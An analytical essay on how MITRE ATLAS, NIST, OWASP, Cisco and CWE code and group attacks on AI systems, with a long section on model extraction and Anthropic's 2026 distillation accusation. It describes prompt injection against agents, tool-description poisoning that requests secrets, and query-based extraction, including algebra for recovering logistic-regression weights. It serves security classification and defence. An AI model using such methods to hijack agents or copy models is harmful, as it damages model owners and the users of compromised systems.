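MITRE gives each technique a number that doesn't describe it, and nests each sub-technique's number under its technique's. It numbers tactics roughly in the order it added them. Reconnaissance comes early in most attacks, but its code, AML.TA0002, follows those of AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging because MITRE added it eight months after them, in January 2022. When MITRE added Lateral Movement, which means spreading from one system to others, in October 2025, it used the code AML.TA0015 and didn't have to change any other tactic's code.

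A technique's code contains no tactic number. MITRE describes "LLM Prompt Injection", AML.T0051, as a possible way into a system, a way around defences and a way to issue privileged commands, which correspond to three tactics. If the code included a tactic, MITRE would have to pick one or issue several codes for the same technique. Because the code uses a serial number instead, MITRE can place the technique in another column of the matrix without changing the code.

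Sub-techniques carry their technique's number. The three under prompt injection are "Direct", "Indirect" and "Triggered", with codes from AML.T0051.000 to AML.T0051.002. These names make little sense without the parent technique, so it helps that the code includes the parent's number. MITRE added "Triggered" in November 2025, two years after the others, and gave it the next number.

This division is sensible because direct prompt injection is by definition a type of prompt injection, while whether prompt injection serves to gain entry or to avoid defences depends on the attacker. Cisco builds the second, less certain relationship into its codes. The first number in a technique's code stands for what Chang and colleagues call its "primary objective". If they change their minds about which objective is primary, they have to change the code or leave it misleading.

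MITRE's design doesn't remove the risk altogether. "AI Intellectual Property Theft" has the code AML.T0048.004, which places it under the technique "External Harms". In the data file, the entry is dated May 2021 and its parent October 2022. Unless one of those dates is wrong, the entry is about 17 months older than its parent and probably had a different code at first.

Each object in the data file also has a UUID (universally unique identifier), a string of 32 hexadecimal digits. Prompt injection's is 6ff098e9-2864-579e-bebb-a0f1c92ec772. A UUID is useless to a human reader, but software could use it to recognise an entry after its code changes.

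It is uncertain whether MITRE's UUIDs would stay the same after such a change. The 5 at the start of the third group means that the UUID is calculated from a name rather than generated at random, so the same name always gives the same UUID. If MITRE calculates the UUID from the code and repeats the calculation for every release, a new code will produce a new UUID. The UUID will stay the same if MITRE calculates it only once and keeps it, or calculates it from something that never changes.

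### A rank as part of the code

OWASP numbers its codes for language model risks in order of priority, so LLM01:2025 is the risk it ranked first. None of the other catalogues' codes show a ranking.

The drawback is that OWASP needs a new set of codes whenever the order changes. Excessive agency was LLM06:2025, but in 2026 it rose to third, the position supply chain risks held in 2025. A test report that mentions only "LLM03" could therefore refer to either risk. Readers need the year to tell them apart, but people tend to leave it out in informal speech and writing.

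Ranked codes also force OWASP to place every risk above or below every other, even where it has no good evidence that one is worse. Because a Top 10 has only ten places, a new risk has to replace an existing entry or merge with one. Organisations with quite different priorities then repeat the ranking whenever they cite the codes in audit reports. For example, excessive agency is likely to be a much greater concern for a company whose assistant can send money than for one whose chatbot can only answer questions.

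OWASP could give each risk a permanent number and publish the ranking beside it. A returning risk would then keep its code, and only its rank would change. But "number one" is easy to remember, which may matter more than easier record-keeping in a list meant to get busy developers started.

### How many entries a code can hold

The number of digits limits how many entries a catalogue can hold. A level with d digits has room for 10^d entries under each parent, or 10^d − 1 if the publisher doesn't use zero. NIST uses one digit for an entry within its category and starts at 1, so each category has room for nine entries. Counting each code in the 2025 index once, by its first two digits, gives these totals.

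| NIST category | Places used | Places free |
|---|---|---|
| Availability Violations (.01) | 6 | 3 |
| Integrity Violations (.02) | 7 | 2 |
| Privacy Compromises (.03) | 9 | 0 |
| Misuse Violations (.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Supply Chain Attacks (.05) | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 23 | 22 |

Privacy Compromises has used all nine of its codes, from .031 for model extraction to .039 for "Compromising connected resources". Almost half of the 45 codes are free, but a new privacy attack can't take one of them without appearing to belong to another category. This is a general weakness of nested codes, because one category can run out while others still have room. If NIST had numbered its entries in one series from 001 to 999, it would have used about 2% of the numbers.

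NIST could number a tenth privacy attack .030, although a reader might mistake that for the category itself. It could use a letter, as in .03A, but that might break software that expects digits. It could also open a second privacy category. Adding a fourth digit would be the worst choice because NIST puts no separator between the category and the entry, so NISTAML.0310 would look like a variant of model extraction.

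ATLAS has room for far more entries. Its four-digit technique numbers start from 0000 and allow 10,000 techniques, and its three-digit sub-technique numbers start from 000 and allow 1,000 sub-techniques under each one. The technique numbers have passed 0090, so MITRE has used only around 1% of them. Even with this extra room, AML.T0024.002 is only two characters longer than NISTAML.031.

Cisco's codes set no fixed limit on the number of entries at each level, because dots separate the numbers and each number can have any length. The 25 kinds of harmful content under AITech-15.1 would not have fitted into a NIST category. Cisco's numbers can vary in length because they have no leading zeros, which also makes the codes sort badly.

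### Why publishers use codes

A catalogue can work without codes of its own. Cisco's earlier table, *The AI security and safety taxonomy*, had columns for names, descriptions and the matching OWASP and ATLAS entries, but none for a Cisco code. NIST added its index only in the second edition of its report. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a presentation on that edition, lists five reasons for adding the index: precise references to attacks and countermeasures, compliance-checking products, a future programming interface, teaching, and readability.

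Precise references matter most to people who write contracts and test reports. Without a code, they would have to cite a page or section number, which can change when NIST adds a chapter. Countermeasures have no codes in the index. The four privacy attacks in the chapter on predictive AI share one section on mitigations, so a reference to NISTAML.031 doesn't single out the measures against model extraction.

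A compliance product could compare the codes a company has tested against with the codes a customer requires, and list the gaps. Another program could send NISTAML.031 to a programming interface and receive the current definition. Both uses need codes that are unique and don't change, but the codes don't have to be nested, since software can look up the parent. Nesting is more useful for teaching and readability, because a student can see from the code which attacks NIST groups together.

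Cisco uses several levels because its readers need different amounts of detail. According to Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security*, executives can work with objectives, security leaders with techniques, and engineers and researchers with sub-techniques. Teams that test AI systems by attacking them can work with procedures, the most detailed level, which have no codes. Because the codes are nested, one finding can be used at every coded level. An engineer records AISubtech-12.1.2, a manager drops the last number to get AITech-12.1, and an executive sees the total for OB-012.

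Chang's slides show how this might work. A Cisco scanner checks a software tool that an AI agent could use and finds hidden instructions in its description that request secrets. The output includes the suspicious text, a severity of "high" and two identifiers, AITech-12.1 ("Tool Exploitation") and AISubtech-12.1.2 ("Tool Poisoning"). But the output lists the objective as "agentic supply chain compromise", while the 12 in both identifiers stands for "Action-Space and Integration Abuse". An executive who uses the listed objective will therefore count the finding under a different objective from one who uses the identifier.

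Chang and colleagues also want organisations to exchange threat reports that use the framework. They propose adding it to STIX, a standard machine-readable format for describing security threats, and sending the reports through a companion system called TAXII. A shared code would let the receiving program identify a prompt injection report without interpreting the sender's wording.

### The link to AIUC-1

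Codes also let another publisher attach requirements to an attack. Cisco has begun to do this with AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents. In a post on Cisco's blog, Chang, Anderson and colleagues link AITech-1.1, direct prompt injection, to three of the standard's requirements. B001 requires outside experts to test resistance to attack, B002 requires detection of hostile input, and B005 requires real-time input filtering.

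These requirement codes are nested too. The framework page from LatticeFlow, which sells AI evaluation tools, lists nine controls under B, the letter for security. As worded there, B001 calls for testing "aligned with a recognized adversarial threat taxonomy". The standard therefore relies on a threat catalogue to define what testers should cover. Cisco, in turn, uses the standard to specify what a company should do about each threat.

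The link is to a technique, so it presumably applies to all three sub-techniques in Cisco's appendix, AISubtech-1.1.1 to AISubtech-1.1.3. If Cisco adds a fourth, the same requirements can cover it without a new line in the table. Someone still has to check that the requirements suit the new variant, because input filters that catch plainly worded instructions may well miss disguised ones.

Chang, Anderson and colleagues write that the three requirements mean the technique is "actively mitigated", but they give no test results. The link shows which controls the two organisations consider relevant, but a certified company could still fall victim to the attack. Chang and colleagues also promised a full table of links between the framework and the standard. According to an unofficial wiki page titled *AIUC-1*, the standard's publisher already provides such a table for Cisco's framework and revises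 the standard every quarter. Anyone who maintains the links therefore has to watch for changes to both the framework and the standard.

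## Parent categories and entries with more than one parent

A parent category is the broader category directly above an entry. Cisco makes direct prompt injection the parent of its variants, so a requirement attached to direct prompt injection can also cover them. The choice of parent affects which defences a company considers and how many attacks of each kind it reports.

### What a parent category does

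A parent category groups related entries, so a reader who finds one also sees the others. In ATLAS, the technique "Exfiltration via AI Inference API" is the parent of membership inference, model inversion and model extraction. An attacker can carry out all three by sending queries to a model, so a team that worries about one should probably look at the other two.

The parent also supplies part of each entry's definition. Every attack under this technique takes private information out through the API, and each sub-technique specifies which information. A sub-technique can cover fewer systems than its parent. MITRE applies "Cost Harvesting" (deliberately running up a victim's computing bill) to predictive, generative and agentic AI, but applies its sub-technique "Agentic Resource Consumption" only to agentic AI.

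Some facts about a parent don't hold for every entry below it. MITRE labels the exfiltration technique "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. Of the entries below it, model extraction is also "realized", but membership inference and model inversion are only "feasible". Someone who checked only the parent would wrongly conclude that attackers had used all three.

A defence listed for a parent category may not work against every attack in it. The main defence that Vassilev and colleagues discuss for privacy attacks on predictive AI is differential privacy, a way of training a model that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. It protects against reconstruction and membership inference, but gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the training data and not the model. A company that chose its defences by category could adopt differential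 privacy and leave its model as easy to copy as before.

MITRE avoids this problem by linking defences to entries one at a time. For example, the defence AML.M0036 limits the resources a single request can use. MITRE links it to Cost Harvesting and to two of its three sub-techniques. The third is "Excessive Queries", in which the attacker sends many requests that each use few resources. MITRE presumably left it out because each request would stay under the limit.

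Parent categories also let analysts count a technique and its sub-techniques together. In one of MITRE's case records, researchers emailed hostile prompts to an AI agent that handled a company's support inbox. One step has the code for "Triggered" prompt injection, AML.T0051.002, and a later step has only the parent's code, AML.T0051. The total for prompt injection is therefore two steps, but an analyst who counted only sub-techniques would miss the later one.

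### Trees and graphs

Each entry in a tree has only one parent, so only one route leads from it up to the root, the single category at the top. Computer folders usually work this way, since each file is in one folder, which is in one larger folder.

In a *directed acyclic graph*, such as a family tree, an entry can have several parents. "Directed" means that each link runs one way, here from the narrower category to the broader one. "Acyclic" means that following the links upwards never leads back to the starting point, just as no one is their own ancestor. If a catalogue put privacy attacks under theft and theft under privacy attacks, each would be broader than the other, and a program adding up cases could loop forever.

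Every tree is a directed acyclic graph, but a graph is not a tree if any entry has more than one parent. Such an entry has more than one route to the top, so adding up the category totals counts it once for each route.

### Repeated entries in NIST's index

The index by Vassilev and colleagues lists 23 attack codes on 36 lines. Some codes are repeated only because the attack applies to both predictive and generative AI, but five codes appear under more than one category.

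| Code | Entry | Parent categories |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.012 | Clean-label Poisoning | Availability, integrity |
| NISTAML.013 | Data Poisoning | Availability, integrity |
| NISTAML.015 | Indirect Prompt Injection | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| NISTAML.018 | Prompt Injection | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor Poisoning | Integrity, privacy |

The repeats are deliberate because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, an attacker can use the same technique for different goals. In clean-label poisoning, for example, the attacker can choose training files but not their labels. Some malware detectors are exposed to this because they learn from files that anyone can submit and that antivirus tools then label. An attacker might submit files that make the detector worse at everything, which NIST counts as an availability violation, or files that make it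 miss one particular program, which violates integrity.

A nested code can show only one of these parents. A reader who sees the number .018 would take prompt injection to be an availability attack. But Vassilev and colleagues attach this code to direct prompting, and their examples of what attackers want from it include misuse, privacy and integrity but not availability. NIST seems to have numbered each attack by the first category in which it appears in the index. All five repeated entries fit this pattern, and four of them have availability numbers because availability comes first in the index.

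The parent links in NIST's index also mean something different from the link between model extraction and exfiltration. In ATLAS, extracting a model through its API is always a kind of exfiltration. NIST lists prompt injection under availability violations, which it can cause but doesn't always. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with other people's access to a system. Hidden instructions that make an email assistant send out confidential files don't meet that definition, because everyone can still use the assistant.

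For model poisoning, NIST does the opposite and gives one name three codes. The code is .011 if the attack violates availability, such as by making the model less accurate overall, and .026 if it violates integrity by causing particular wrong outputs. It is .051 if the tampering takes place in the supply chain. Each code has one parent, so a case with one code counts only once, but an analyst who wants the total for model poisoning has to know about all three. The codes also overlap, because .051 describes where the tampering happens and the other two describe its results. If a company downloads an image classifier with a hidden backdoor, both .051 and .026 fit.

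NIST combines the two approaches for indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues give the entry three parents, but they also use narrower codes for what the attack achieves. These include .016 for availability attacks, .027 for misaligned outputs, and .036 and .039 for two kinds of privacy compromise. The leak from the email assistant fits .039, "Compromising connected resources", whose only parent is privacy. Analysts could avoid most of the double counting by using these codes.

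The index doesn't show how the narrower codes relate to indirect prompt injection. It lists .039 beside .015 rather than below it, and omits .016. It also omits .017, the code for injected instructions that keep a model busy with slow tasks. A program built from the index would reject both missing codes as invalid. Three availability numbers look free in the index, but these two codes are already in use, so only .019 is free.

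The split between predictive and generative AI causes another problem for software. Availability has the code NISTAML.01 in both halves of the index, but prompt injection, which is listed under it, appears only in the generative half. If a programmer stores availability as one category with both types of AI as parents, a program that follows the links up from prompt injection will wrongly report it as an attack on predictive AI. To avoid this, the programmer would have to store two availability categories with the same code.

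### Two kinds of link in ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS data file uses separate links for "is a kind of" and "can be used for". A "specializes" link connects a sub-technique to its technique, and an "achieves" link connects a technique to a tactic. Each sub-technique specializes exactly one technique, so these links form small trees. A technique can achieve several tactics, so the catalogue as a whole is a graph rather than a tree.

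For example, "Manipulate AI Model" (AML.T0018) is listed under two tactics, AI Attack Staging and Persistence. An attacker might alter a model to prepare a later attack or to keep access to the victim's system. AML.T0053, which covers the misuse of an AI agent's tools, is listed under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

Most of the 101 techniques in MITRE's file have only one tactic. Eight have more than one, while five of the 23 entries in NIST's index have more than one parent. Prompt injection is linked only to Execution, so it doesn't appear in the Defense Evasion column, although MITRE describes other uses for it, such as getting around defences.

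Sub-techniques have the same tactics as their parent, which doesn't always suit them. "Embed Malware" is a sub-technique of Manipulate AI Model, so it is linked to AI Attack Staging and Persistence. According to MITRE's description, embedded malware may also let the attacker run code, control a system remotely or steal data. ATLAS has a tactic for each of these goals, but the file doesn't link the sub-technique to any of those tactics.

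MITRE's catalogue can list a technique under several tactics, but when MITRE records a real case, it chooses one tactic for each step. The technique of evading a model, AML.T0015, can serve Initial Access, Defense Evasion or Impact. In one case, phishing sites with altered company logos got past a model for detecting imitations of well-known brands, and MITRE recorded the step as Defense Evasion. In another, researchers used live deepfake video to pass a face check and log in as someone else, which MITRE recorded as Initial Access. Because each step has only one tactic, an analyst can count steps by tactic without counting any twice.

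### One objective per technique in Cisco's framework

Cisco's rule of one objective per technique keeps the totals correct, but some cases are counted under the wrong objective. For example, Chang and colleagues place "Detection Evasion", AITech-9.2, under Supply Chain Compromise, but write that it helps attackers with nearly all the other objectives. If a thief avoids detection while copying a model, recording this technique adds a case to Supply Chain Compromise even if no supplier was involved.

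The other objectives appear only in the report's prose, so a program that reads the codes will miss them. This matters most when a company plans its tests. Chang and colleagues suggest that an organisation worried about its AI system's communications should test against every technique under that objective. A company that did the same for privilege escalation would miss multi-agent prompt injection, because Cisco places it under goal hijacking. The report says attackers can also use this technique to gain higher privileges by taking over a powerful agent.

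Chang and colleagues describe two specialist lists from Cisco, one with 22 supply chain threats and one with 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The threats in both lists link back to Cisco's main framework. For example, "Model extraction or weight reconstruction" is among the runtime threats in the supply chain list, while the main framework has a separate objective for model theft. Someone who checks suppliers can start from the supply chain list instead of the main framework.

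### Several views of the same entries in CWE

CWE, the catalogue of software weaknesses, does this more systematically. It has several *views*, which arrange entries from the same collection for different groups of readers. SQL injection is CWE-89 in all of them, because the identifier doesn't encode the entry's parent, which changes between views. In the view for researchers, the parent is CWE-943, a broader weakness in how programs build data queries. In the view for software developers, it is a category for data neutralisation problems. A simplified view for labelling published vulnerabilities puts SQL injection directly under injection, CWE-74.

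Each parent link in CWE belongs to a particular view, so an analyst can choose one view for a report and ignore the links in the others. An entry can still have several parents within one view, and CWE's data format lets editors mark one of them as primary.

NIST could publish one view that groups attacks by the property they violate and another that groups them by method. The second could put direct and indirect prompt injection under a shared parent, which the current index doesn't have. But someone would have to place every new entry in both views, and anyone comparing two reports would need to check that both used the same view.

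### Counting incidents that have several parents

Suppose a company records ten incidents of prompt injection (.018), which has four parents in NIST's index, and five of model extraction (.031), which has one. If an analyst counts the incidents in each parent category and adds up the results, the total is 10 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 45 instead of 15.

In general, if incident i has pᵢ different parents, the category totals for n incidents add up to p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. This sum equals n only if every incident has exactly one parent. Each extra parent adds one to the sum, which is why the example is 30 too high. If an incident has two codes with the same parent, that parent should count only once.

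The simplest correction is to report the 15 incidents as a separate figure and never add up the categories. That removes the impossible total, but the category figures can still mislead. The ten incidents under availability are attacks of a type that can violate availability, but judging by the codes alone, anywhere from 0 to 10 of them may have done so. For privacy, the number of actual violations could be anywhere from 5 to 15.

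The table compares counting under every parent with three other methods. The last column assumes that the company investigated the ten prompt injections and found that six exposed private data, three got around restrictions on the model's use, and one corrupted its output.

| Category | Every parent | Parent in the code | Equal fractions | Result of each incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
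| Integrity | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Privacy | 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Misuse | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The second method gives each entry a *primary parent* and ignores the others. If the primary parent is the one in the code, a program can convert years of old records in seconds. But it will classify every prompt injection as an availability violation, so the company might buy extra computing capacity when its real problem is leaked data. NIST could choose a better primary parent for prompt injection, but any fixed choice would be wrong for some incidents.

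*Fractional weights* divide each incident equally among its parent categories, so each prompt injection adds a quarter to each of its four parents. The total is correct and no category disappears. However, the weights depend on how many headings NIST uses, not on what happened in each incident. If NIST added a fifth parent, each share would fall to a fifth, and last year's chart would change without any new incidents. Readers may also find a count such as 2.5 availability violations hard to interpret. Weights based on past cases would be more realistic, but calculating them would require investigating enough cases first.

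The last method uses *facets*, which are separate attributes recorded for each incident. These could include the attacker's method, the property violated, the route and the type of system. Prompt injection would then be a method with no parent among the properties, and NIST could replace the three codes for model poisoning with one. Landwehr and colleagues similarly classified each software flaw three times. The totals within a facet add up to the number of incidents if each incident has one value for that facet.

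Some incidents violate two properties, for instance when an attacker steals files and then shuts the assistant down. The investigator can record only the more serious violation, which loses information about the other, or answer yes or no for each property. With yes-or-no answers, the company could report that 11 of its 15 incidents compromised privacy, but it couldn't add the figures for the four properties together, because some incidents would be counted more than once.

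Facets also take the most work. If the evidence for one is missing, the company has to report an "unknown" group, or its totals will fall short. Old records are a particular problem because a program can't tell from the code .018 what the attacker achieved. A contract would also have to name a combination of values instead of citing a single code.

Giving an entry several parents makes it easier to find and does little harm in a catalogue that people use only to look up attacks and defences. In statistics, however, the same incident can be counted under each parent, so a company that publishes them should record at least the method and the violated property separately. This would remove most of the double counting, because all five entries with several parents in NIST's index are methods that can violate more than one property.

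## Model extraction: stealing a model, stealing its data, or breach of contract

Model extraction has a single parent in NIST's index, so it doesn't cause the double counting that prompt injection does. Deciding what counts as model extraction is harder. Catalogues disagree about whether the attacker has to obtain the model's parameters or only imitate its answers, and they place the attack under privacy, exfiltration, theft or excessive consumption. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of extracting the capabilities of its language model, Claude, by training on Claude's answers. This also raises the question of whether buying a model's answers and learning from them is an attack at all.

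### What counts as extraction

Vassilev and colleagues define model extraction in their glossary as obtaining details of a model's architecture (how its parts are arranged) or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The attacker can't see either and usually has to infer them from the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first such attacks, which targeted online services that offered logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks.

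For logistic regression, a simple model that estimates a probability, extraction takes little more than school algebra. The model turns d input values x into a probability p, using d weights w and a constant b:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chooses x and reads p from the answer, so each query gives one linear equation. Finding all d + 1 unknowns therefore takes only d + 1 suitable queries. A service that returns only "yes" or "no" reveals much less with each answer.

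Large neural networks are far harder to copy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues showed that exact extraction is impossible. One reason is that different parameters can produce identical outputs. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so no query can show which arrangement the owner has. A thief could do just as well with a copy that behaves identically, but even finding one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

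Attackers therefore settle for an approximate copy, and researchers judge it in two ways. *Accuracy* is how often the copy is right, and *fidelity* is how often it agrees with the original. For an original model f, a copy g and a random input x with the correct answer y:

accuracy = Pr[g(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[g(x) = f(x)]

Suppose the original answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. A copy that repeats all 100 answers, mistakes included, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A copy that gets the same 90 right and five more has 95% accuracy, but its fidelity is at most 95%. The second copy is the better product to sell, but the first is more useful for preparing an evasion attack because the attacker needs a stand-in that makes the same mistakes as the target.

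An attacker may also recover only part of a model. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues queried commercial language models and worked out the size of the models' internal representation and the contents of one layer. That is model extraction by NIST's definition, although nobody could run the result as a model. It doesn't meet MITRE's definition, which requires a working copy trained on the target's answers.

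Training a copy on a model's answers, by contrast, fits MITRE's definition exactly but falls outside NIST's glossary entry, because it reveals neither the architecture nor the parameters. NIST's chapter on predictive AI is less strict and discusses copies that only perform as well as the original, so an analyst could defend either reading of NIST. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches NISTAML.031 to AML.T0024.002 without qualification, but the two codes have less in common than the match suggests.

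### The neighbouring attacks

Model extraction differs from the attacks that people confuse it with in what the attacker obtains. The codes in the first four rows follow the matches by Kiribuchi and colleagues.

| Attack | What the attacker obtains | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Parameters, or a working copy | NISTAML.031 | AML.T0024.002 |
| Model inversion | Typical features of a group in the training data | NISTAML.032 | AML.T0024.001 |
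| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | NISTAML.033 | AML.T0024.000 |
| Training-data extraction | Passages that the model memorised | NISTAML.038 | AML.T0057 |
| Theft of the weight file | The original model | No entry of its own | AML.T0025 |

Vassilev and colleagues note that model inversion can't directly reconstruct the training data. It yields only a likeness, whereas training-data extraction can return the original text. The attacker gives a language model the opening of a passage, and the model completes it with memorized text, which sometimes includes a real person's email address or phone number. The results can be unreliable because the model may attach an address to the wrong person.

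Attackers also combine these attacks. An attacker who has collected thousands of a model's completions can use membership inference to pick out those that came from the training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is also often a step towards other attacks.

An attacker who steals the weight file gets the exact model, which queries can't provide. In MITRE's case AML.CS0058, researchers from Skyld recovered model files from the Google Photos app for Android. The models were inside the app, so the researchers didn't need to query them and train an imitation. MITRE classified this step as AML.T0025, exfiltration by conventional computer intrusion.

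Some attacks fall between extraction by query and theft of a file. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks by measuring the electromagnetic signals a device emits while running them. Vassilev and colleagues include this under model extraction, although the same section describes the attacker as submitting queries. Kiribuchi and colleagues have a separate category for Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs a computer's memory cells to infer what neighbouring cells contain. They match it to NISTAML.031 and find no equivalent in ATLAS.

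Distillation is a training method in which one model learns from another's outputs, so it doesn't belong in the table. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. An analyst therefore can't tell from a company's use of distillation alone whether there was an attack.

### Four placements, four questions

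NIST classifies extraction by the property it violates, confidentiality, which its index puts under "Privacy Compromises". Vassilev and colleagues explain in a footnote that "privacy" here refers to the loss of confidential information about a model. If the leak leads to identity theft, for example, they count that as a further privacy violation, one that affects individuals.

NIST's glossary lists "model privacy attacks" and "data privacy attacks" as separate terms, but the codes for both begin with NISTAML.03. A data protection officer who counts incidents by that prefix will include cases where someone copied a model without exposing any personal data.

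NIST's index doesn't list model extraction under generative AI, but the generative AI chapter discusses it in a section coded NISTAML.038, "Data Extraction". One analyst might therefore file a copied language model under .031 because of that code's name, while another might use .038 because of the chapter. The better choice is .031, because using .038 would mix copied models with leaked documents and personal details.

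MITRE uses separate codes for how the attacker took the model (AML.T0024.002 and AML.T0025) and what the owner lost (AML.T0048.004, "AI Intellectual Property Theft"). The Google Photos case and the campaigns against Claude have different codes for the taking but the same code for the loss, so an analyst can count copying through an API separately from stolen files or together with them. The total for AML.T0048.004 may include stolen training data, which MITRE also treats as intellectual property.

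Cisco's taxonomy, by Chang and colleagues, groups attacks by the attacker's objective and gives model theft its own objective, OB-010. This suits a company whose model is its most valuable asset, because it can find the relevant tests in one place. But OB-010 also includes "Sensitive Data Reconstruction" and "Model Inversion", which both yield training data. Attacks that expose information about training data are therefore split between OB-010 and OB-008, "Data Privacy Violations", which contains membership inference and "Training Data Exposure".

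If an attacker queries a hospital's model and recovers a patient's details, the hospital could plausibly classify the attack as sensitive data reconstruction, model inversion or training data exposure. Under either of the first two, it would count the attack as model theft, although nobody has copied the model. Cisco could avoid this by moving both entries to OB-008. Keeping them in OB-010 makes sense only if OB-010 is for attacks that work by querying a model, but membership inference also works that way.

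OWASP organises its lists by the weaknesses a developer should fix. Its first list for language models had an entry called "Model Theft", a name that could cover both stealing a weight file and training a copy on the model's answers. The 2025 list has no separate entry for theft and deals with extraction under "unbounded consumption". This grouping is practical because a missing limit on requests lets one customer run up enormous costs and another collect enough answers to train a copy. It works less well for a developer looking for advice on stolen weight files, because a thief who downloads the file from a badly protected server may never send the model a request.

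### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

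MITRE recorded the campaigns as case AML.CS0056, with seven steps.

| Step | What MITRE recorded | Code | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using proxy services to reach Claude | AML.T0008.005 | Resource Development |
| 2 | Generating large sets of prompts | AML.T0065 | Resource Development |
| 3 | Querying the API through fraudulent accounts | AML.T0040 | AI Model Access |
| 4 | Training on Claude's responses | AML.T0024.002 | Exfiltration |
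| 5 | Gaining capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost | AML.T0048.004 | Impact |
| 6 | Possible use in cyber operations, disinformation or surveillance | AML.T0048.002 | Impact |
| 7 | Possible harm to users of the new models | AML.T0048.003 | Impact |

The last two steps are only possibilities. MITRE says that the new models "could be used" for malicious purposes and might expose users to harmful outputs. Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, but its statement includes no tests of the models. An analyst who counts cases by code will still count this one under societal harm and user harm.

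Step 3 is an awkward fit for a different reason. MITRE defines AML.T0040 as gaining access to a model through "legitimate access" to its API, but describes the accounts in this case as fraudulent. The code covers the companies' use of the ordinary route to the model, but the allegation that they lied to get in appears only in MITRE's description.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation. It attributed each campaign with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. But it published its conclusions without the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on advanced chips. The accusation may still be true, but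 MITRE's step descriptions present it as established fact. A field for disputed claims would help anyone who relies on ATLAS for evidence.

The other catalogues fit the case less closely. NISTAML.031 applies only on the broad reading, because Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone learned Claude's architecture or parameters. In Cisco's framework, the obvious choice is AISubtech-10.1.1, "API Query Stealing", but AISubtech-18.2.1, "Abuse of APIs for Mass Automation", also describes what happened. The second belongs to the objective for system misuse, so the choice affects whether the case counts as theft.

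Under OWASP's heading, the developer would first limit requests. But 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. The real distribution was probably uneven, but a limit low enough to stop the average account might also have stopped many honest customers. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits. Anthropic relies more on recognising coordinated accounts and on stricter checks for the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploit.

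Some of the reported activity doesn't look like copying. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, using it as a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs during training). A model trained on Claude's grades may improve without coming to resemble Claude. Under MITRE's definition, by contrast, the new model learns to imitate the target's answers.

MiniMax's reported behaviour also suggests that it wanted good training material more than a replica. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Someone trying to reproduce one particular model would have had little reason to switch. In the terms used for judging copies, MiniMax seems to have wanted accuracy and cared little about fidelity. "Capability extraction", which Anthropic uses, describes this better than "model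 extraction".

### Attack, breach of terms or competition

Companies have long bought their rivals' products to learn from them. A carmaker can take apart a competitor's car and use what it finds, and a software company can study a competing program and build one that does the same job. If a model's answers are a product like any other, a customer who learns from them is competing in the usual way. In its report on the accusation, Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

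Anthropic would presumably reply to this by pointing to the pattern of use. It gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and concedes that this may seem harmless. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. An investigator therefore has to classify the campaign as a whole, because it can be an attack even if no single query is.

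The pattern is good evidence that someone is collecting training data, but weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because a customer with permission to train on the answers could send much the same prompts. Such a customer would not need a network of false accounts, however.

Whether there was permission depends, at least formally, on the seller's terms. Anthropic says the three companies broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions. Its statement doesn't cite any law, though Fortune described this as an alleged violation of "corporate law". A breach of terms is normally a matter of contract, and a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a company bought access from a reseller, it may be hard to show that the company accepted Anthropic's terms.

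Using false accounts is more serious than breaking a contract term, because the user obtains by deception what the seller has refused to supply. US trade secret law similarly treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret but permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. It is harder to say whether answers that Anthropic sells to the public can reveal a trade secret.

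Three companies might each train a model on a million answers from the same competitor's model. Company A's contract allows this. Company B has a genuine account, but its terms forbid training on the answers. Company C uses false names because the competitor has refused to do business with it. In ordinary language, A is competing, B is breaking its contract, and C comes closest to an attack. According to Anthropic, the three Chinese companies were in C's position.

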